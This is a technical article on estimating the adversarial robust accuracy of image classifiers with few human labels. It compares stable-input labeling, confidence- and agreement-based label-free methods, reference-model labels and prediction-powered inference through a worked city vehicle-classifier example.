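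Relative robustness could be higher for the self-consistent student than for the teacher-anchored one, even though the self-consistent student is less accurate on both clean and attacked images. With 50,000 distorted images and $\beta=12$, the published accuracies are consistent with a score of 23% to 77% for the self-consistent student and 34% to 71% for the teacher-anchored one.

The lack of labels doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Bianchettin and colleagues gave the self-consistency method true labels for its first term, with $\beta=6$ and undistorted images, the student reached 79.22% clean and 45.68% robust accuracy, almost the same as without labels.

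Anchoring to the teacher didn't always give higher robust accuracy. On distorted ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255 and $\beta=2$, the self-consistent student had a robust accuracy of 7.17% and the teacher-anchored one 3.96%, with clean accuracies within a point of each other. The experiments also don't test consistency on its own, since both methods include the first term, which ties the student's clean predictions to the teacher's. Without that term, the self-consistency formula wouldn't penalize a constant output.

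Anyone who trains for consistency should therefore also track the share of images on which the student gives the teacher's clean prediction under every perturbation the attack tries. This measure needs no labels either, and a student that always predicts the same class would get credit only for the images the teacher puts in that class. However, a student would still get credit for consistently repeating the teacher's mistakes.

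## Estimating robust accuracy with a small number of labels

Robust accuracy is relative robustness multiplied by the classifier's accuracy on stable inputs, the ones that withstood the attack. A tester who has already run the attack therefore needs labels only for a random sample of those inputs. In the example below, 200 labels give a margin of error of about three percentage points. Labels from another model can narrow the margin slightly, but they are a poor replacement for human labels.

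### Labeling only the stable inputs

An input counts toward robust accuracy if its prediction is both stable and right, so

$$R=S\times q,\qquad q=\Pr\big[h(x)=c(x)\mid x\text{ is stable}\big]$$

An unstable input fails the test for robust accuracy whatever its label is, so there is no reason to label it.

Suppose the city attacks its vehicle classifier on 10,000 unlabeled images, and 6,200 predictions withstand the attack. Someone labels 200 of those 6,200 images, drawn at random, and finds that the classifier is right on 176. Then $S$ is 62%, $q$ is 88%, and the estimate of robust accuracy is

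$$0.62\times0.88=54.6\%$$

Both factors have sampling error. With $m$ labels and $N$ attacked images, the 95% margin is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{S^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m}+q^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

The first term under the square root is 0.000203 and the second is 0.000018, which gives a margin of 2.9 points. Nearly all of it comes from having only 200 labeled images. Labeling 800 would reduce the margin to 1.6 points, while attacking more images would hardly change it.

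A standard test on 200 labeled images, drawn at random from all 10,000, would have a margin of 6.9 points. To reach 2.9 points, it would need about 1,120 labels. If $N$ is large, labeling only stable inputs takes about

$$\frac{W}{1-R}$$

times as many labels as the standard test, where $W$ is the stably wrong share. Here that is 7.4% divided by 45.4%, or about one sixth. The saving disappears for a classifier whose predictions never change, because then every failure is a stably wrong input.

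The sample has to be random. If the labelers skip dark or blurred images, $q$ will probably come out too high. They should also work from the unaltered images without seeing the classifier's predictions, which could influence their answers.

Perturbations that the attack misses can make the 54.6% estimate too high, and the margin of 2.9 points doesn't cover this error. The tester can reuse the labels if they later find a better attack. Suppose the new attack changes another 400 predictions, including 13 of the 200 labeled ones. The other 187 are still a random sample of the images that withstand both attacks. If the classifier is right on 165 of them, the new estimate is $0.58\times0.882$, or 51.2%. The tester can get a lower limit by doing the same calculation with images that have a certificate.

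### Labeling a random sample

Many testers would probably label a random sample of all the images instead, to measure clean accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right on 150 of 200 such images, so clean accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of six points. If relative robustness is 62%, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 62%, even before allowing for sampling error.

The range is this wide only if the tester can't match the labels to the attack results, for example because another team measured clean accuracy on its own sample from the same cameras. A tester who knows which of the 200 labeled images withstood the attack can estimate $q$ from those images (about 124), which are a random sample of the stable inputs. Multiplying that estimate by the $S$ from all 10,000 images gives robust accuracy with a margin of about 3.6 points. So most of the improvement over the standard test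 comes from using the attack results on the unlabeled images, and the rest comes from labeling only stable ones.

Labeling only stable inputs is better for estimating the robust accuracy of one model. Labeling a random sample is better for comparing several models, because the same labeled images can be used for every model, while the set of stable inputs differs from model to model. A random sample also gives clean accuracy, which tells the city how well the classifier works when nobody attacks it.

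If the city wants both figures for one model, it can label a second sample, say 100 of the 3,800 unstable images. If the clean prediction is right on 54 of them, clean accuracy is $0.62\times0.88+0.38\times0.54$, or 75.1%, with a margin of 4.7 points.

When testing several budgets, the tester should draw the sample from the images that are stable at the smallest budget. Any image that is stable at a larger budget is also stable at a smaller one, so the same labels can be reused at every budget, although fewer of them apply as the budget grows.

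### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy on new data without new labels. Most use the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its top class. If the average confidence on a set of images is 80%, the simplest method estimates that 80% of the predictions are right. Modern networks are usually overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high.

Three common corrections use labeled images from the original domain, such as the maker's daytime test set. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the daytime images. Difference of confidences assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If daytime accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 94% to 82% at night, the estimated night accuracy is 78%. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold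 that 90% of daytime images exceed, to match the 90% accuracy, and estimates night accuracy as the share of night images that exceed it.

All three can fail on rare classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that a network trained on unbalanced data is often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can't suit both. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

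To use such a method for robust accuracy, the tester must estimate $q$ rather than clean accuracy. Stable predictions, including the wrong ones, are probably more confident than average. The tester should therefore also attack the daytime images and fit the correction only to those whose predictions don't change.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach is to compare two models. On data similar to their training data, two networks trained the same way from different random starts often disagree on about the same share of images as each gets wrong, so the share on which they agree estimates their accuracy.

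However, two models also agree when they make the same mistake. In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to give consistent predictions on unlabeled images so that each could correct the other's errors. The networks gradually converged to the same function and stopped correcting each other. Agreement between models trained to agree is therefore poor evidence that their predictions are correct.

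### How reliable the label-free estimates are

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 1,444 models and 29 datasets that differed from the training data. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the exact reverse. The last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

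| Dataset | What differs from the training data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a new collection of similar photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue images from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
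| CheXpert | chest X-rays from one group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial damage, which most earlier studies had used to test them. On iWildCam, whose change of cameras most resembles the city's, none of the ten methods reached 0.7. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, models that agreed more with others tended to be less accurate.

Even with a good ranking, the estimated accuracies could all be ten points too high. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in percentage points on 18 test sets.

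| Method | Average error | Smallest and largest error on a test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 points | 2.0 and 22.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 points | 2.0 and 22.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 points | 2.5 and 19.5 |
| Disagreement between networks | 14.9 points | 6.0 and 31.3 |

These methods can't be reliable for every kind of change. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish a new type of delivery van from an ambulance. The images, predictions and confidences could be the same for either vehicle, so they can't be used to calculate how many predictions are right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about methods that output a set of likely classes. If the data may change in any way, old labels and new unlabeled inputs don't determine how the model's scores behave for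 each true class, but labeling a sample of the new data does.

### Labels from a stronger model

A tester can also label the images with a larger or more general reference model and use those labels in a standard robustness test. An image then passes if the classifier predicts the reference model's label under every perturbation the attack tries. The share of images that pass differs from robust accuracy by at most the share on which the classifier's prediction is stable and the reference model's label is wrong.

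Suppose the city's reference model agrees with the classifier on 5,400 of the 6,000 stable images that nobody has labeled, or 90%. Taking the reference model's labels as true gives a robust accuracy of $0.62\times0.90$, or 55.8%. The 200 human-labeled images show how far to trust this:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model agrees with it | 172 | 10 |
| Reference model disagrees with it | 4 | 14 |

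The two models agree on 182 of the 200 images, but the classifier is right on only 176. On ten images, both models give the same wrong answer, and these count as correct in $q$. On four others, the classifier is right but the reference model is wrong, so these are left out of $q$. As a result, $q$ is too high by six images, or three percentage points.

A more accurate reference model can give a worse estimate. Suppose a new reference model corrects the four errors that only the old one made, but still makes the ten errors shared with the classifier. The new model and the classifier agree on 186 images, so $q$ is five points too high instead of three. Shared errors are likely if both models learned from similar data or if the images are unclear. So the tester should choose a reference model that is accurate and whose errors differ from the classifier's.

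Li and colleagues tried two general image models, CLIP and SigLIP, as reference models. Taking CLIP's labels as true gave an average error of 10.3 points, and SigLIP's gave 9.2. Both were worse than thresholded confidence, which doesn't need a second model. Newer models would probably label these images more accurately, but they might still make some of the same errors as the tested classifier.

Their own method, FRAP, combines the two models' answers in three steps:

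1. Rescale the reference model's probabilities so that they are as close as possible to the classifier's across the new images.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, with more weight on whichever model is more confident.
3. Score how well the classifier's output matches this average, and count the image as an error if the score is below a limit set on labeled images from the original domain.

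With CLIP, this reduced the average error to 6.5 points. Part of the improvement must come from the labeled images used to set the limit, because replacing CLIP's probabilities with random ones still gave an error of 8.1 points.

A small number of human labels can do better than an average error of 6.5 points. If someone labels 40 images drawn at random from the new data, the accuracy estimate will be off by about 6.3 points on average when the true accuracy is 50%, and by less when it is higher or lower. A city that can get 40 images labeled has little reason to rely on a label-free estimate alone.

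### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the machine's estimate, measure its bias on the human-labeled sample, and subtract that bias. For the city, let $Y$ be 1 if the classifier is right according to the human label, and let $F$ be 1 if it agrees with the reference model. The estimate of $q$ is

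$$\hat q=\text{average of }F\text{ on the 6,000 images}-\text{average of }(F-Y)\text{ on the 200 images}$$

This is 90% minus 3%, or 87%, which gives a robust accuracy of 53.9%. The reference model can have any amount of bias, because the human labels let us measure it and correct for it. But those labels have to come from a random sample of the same stable images. Labels from daytime images would correct for the wrong errors.

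The variance of the estimate has a part from each group of images:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F-Y)}{200}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{6{,}000}$$

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that reduces $\operatorname{Var}(F-Y)$ to the share of images on which $F$ and $Y$ differ, minus the square of the bias. Here, that is $0.07-0.03^2 \approx 0.069$, compared with 0.106 for the variance of $Y$ alone. Using the machine labels therefore reduces the margin of error for robust accuracy from 2.9 to 2.5 points, even after including the uncertainty in $S$.

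A poor reference model can widen the margin instead. If the reference model agreed with the classifier on a random 80% of images, regardless of which predictions were right, the margin for $q$ would be about 1.6 times as wide as with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying $F$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both averages. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the machine labels, and setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely $F$ and $Y$ are related, and is about 0.7 in the city's case. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the machine labels are biased.

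| Method | Robust accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 54.6% | 2.9 points |
| Machine labels taken as true | 55.8% | 1.0 point, ignoring the machine's errors |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | 53.9% | 2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=0.7$ | 54.1% | 2.3 points |

Machine labels taken as true have the smallest margin but the least trustworthy one, because it covers only sampling error.

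*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a simple rule for planning a study. If there are many more machine labels than human ones, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between $F$ and $Y$. In the city's example, the squared correlation is 0.41, so 200 human labels give about the same precision as 330 would without machine labels. A squared correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of human labels needed by up to 90%. The paper also shows that for yes-or-no labels, no asymptotically unbiased method can do better.

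Such a high correlation is hard to achieve for a good classifier. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a model judging another model's answers is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. The city may find it simpler to label another hundred images than to set up and check a second model.

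The usual margin is also less reliable when there are few human labels. In that case, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends bootstrap methods, which estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. This matters here because the correction depends on just the 14 images where $F$ and $Y$ differ.

### Why imperfect labels do less harm in training

Two studies from 2019 used machine labels to train robust models and found that wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. This finding sometimes makes people optimistic about machine labels, but neither study used them to test models.

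Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on labeled images, used it to generate labels, called pseudo-labels, for additional images, and then trained a robust network on both sets. The table shows their results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, under attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Training data | Robust accuracy |
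|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled images | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 86.4% |

Replacing the true labels of the extra images with pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Adding 32,000 unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images had true labels.

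Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than without the extra images. In ordinary training, however, clean accuracy fell by almost 0.8 points for every extra percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels. Their explanation is that the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, which it can learn even from a mislabeled image.

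The quality of pseudo-labels matters in some cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network with 4,000 true labels and found that more accurate pseudo-labels significantly raised both clean and robust accuracy. Wrong pseudo-labels also did more harm as the number of unlabeled images grew.

Testing has no such tolerance for wrong labels, because each one can make a failure count as a success or the reverse. If 23% of the labels in a test set are wrong, measured robust accuracy can be off by up to 23 points.
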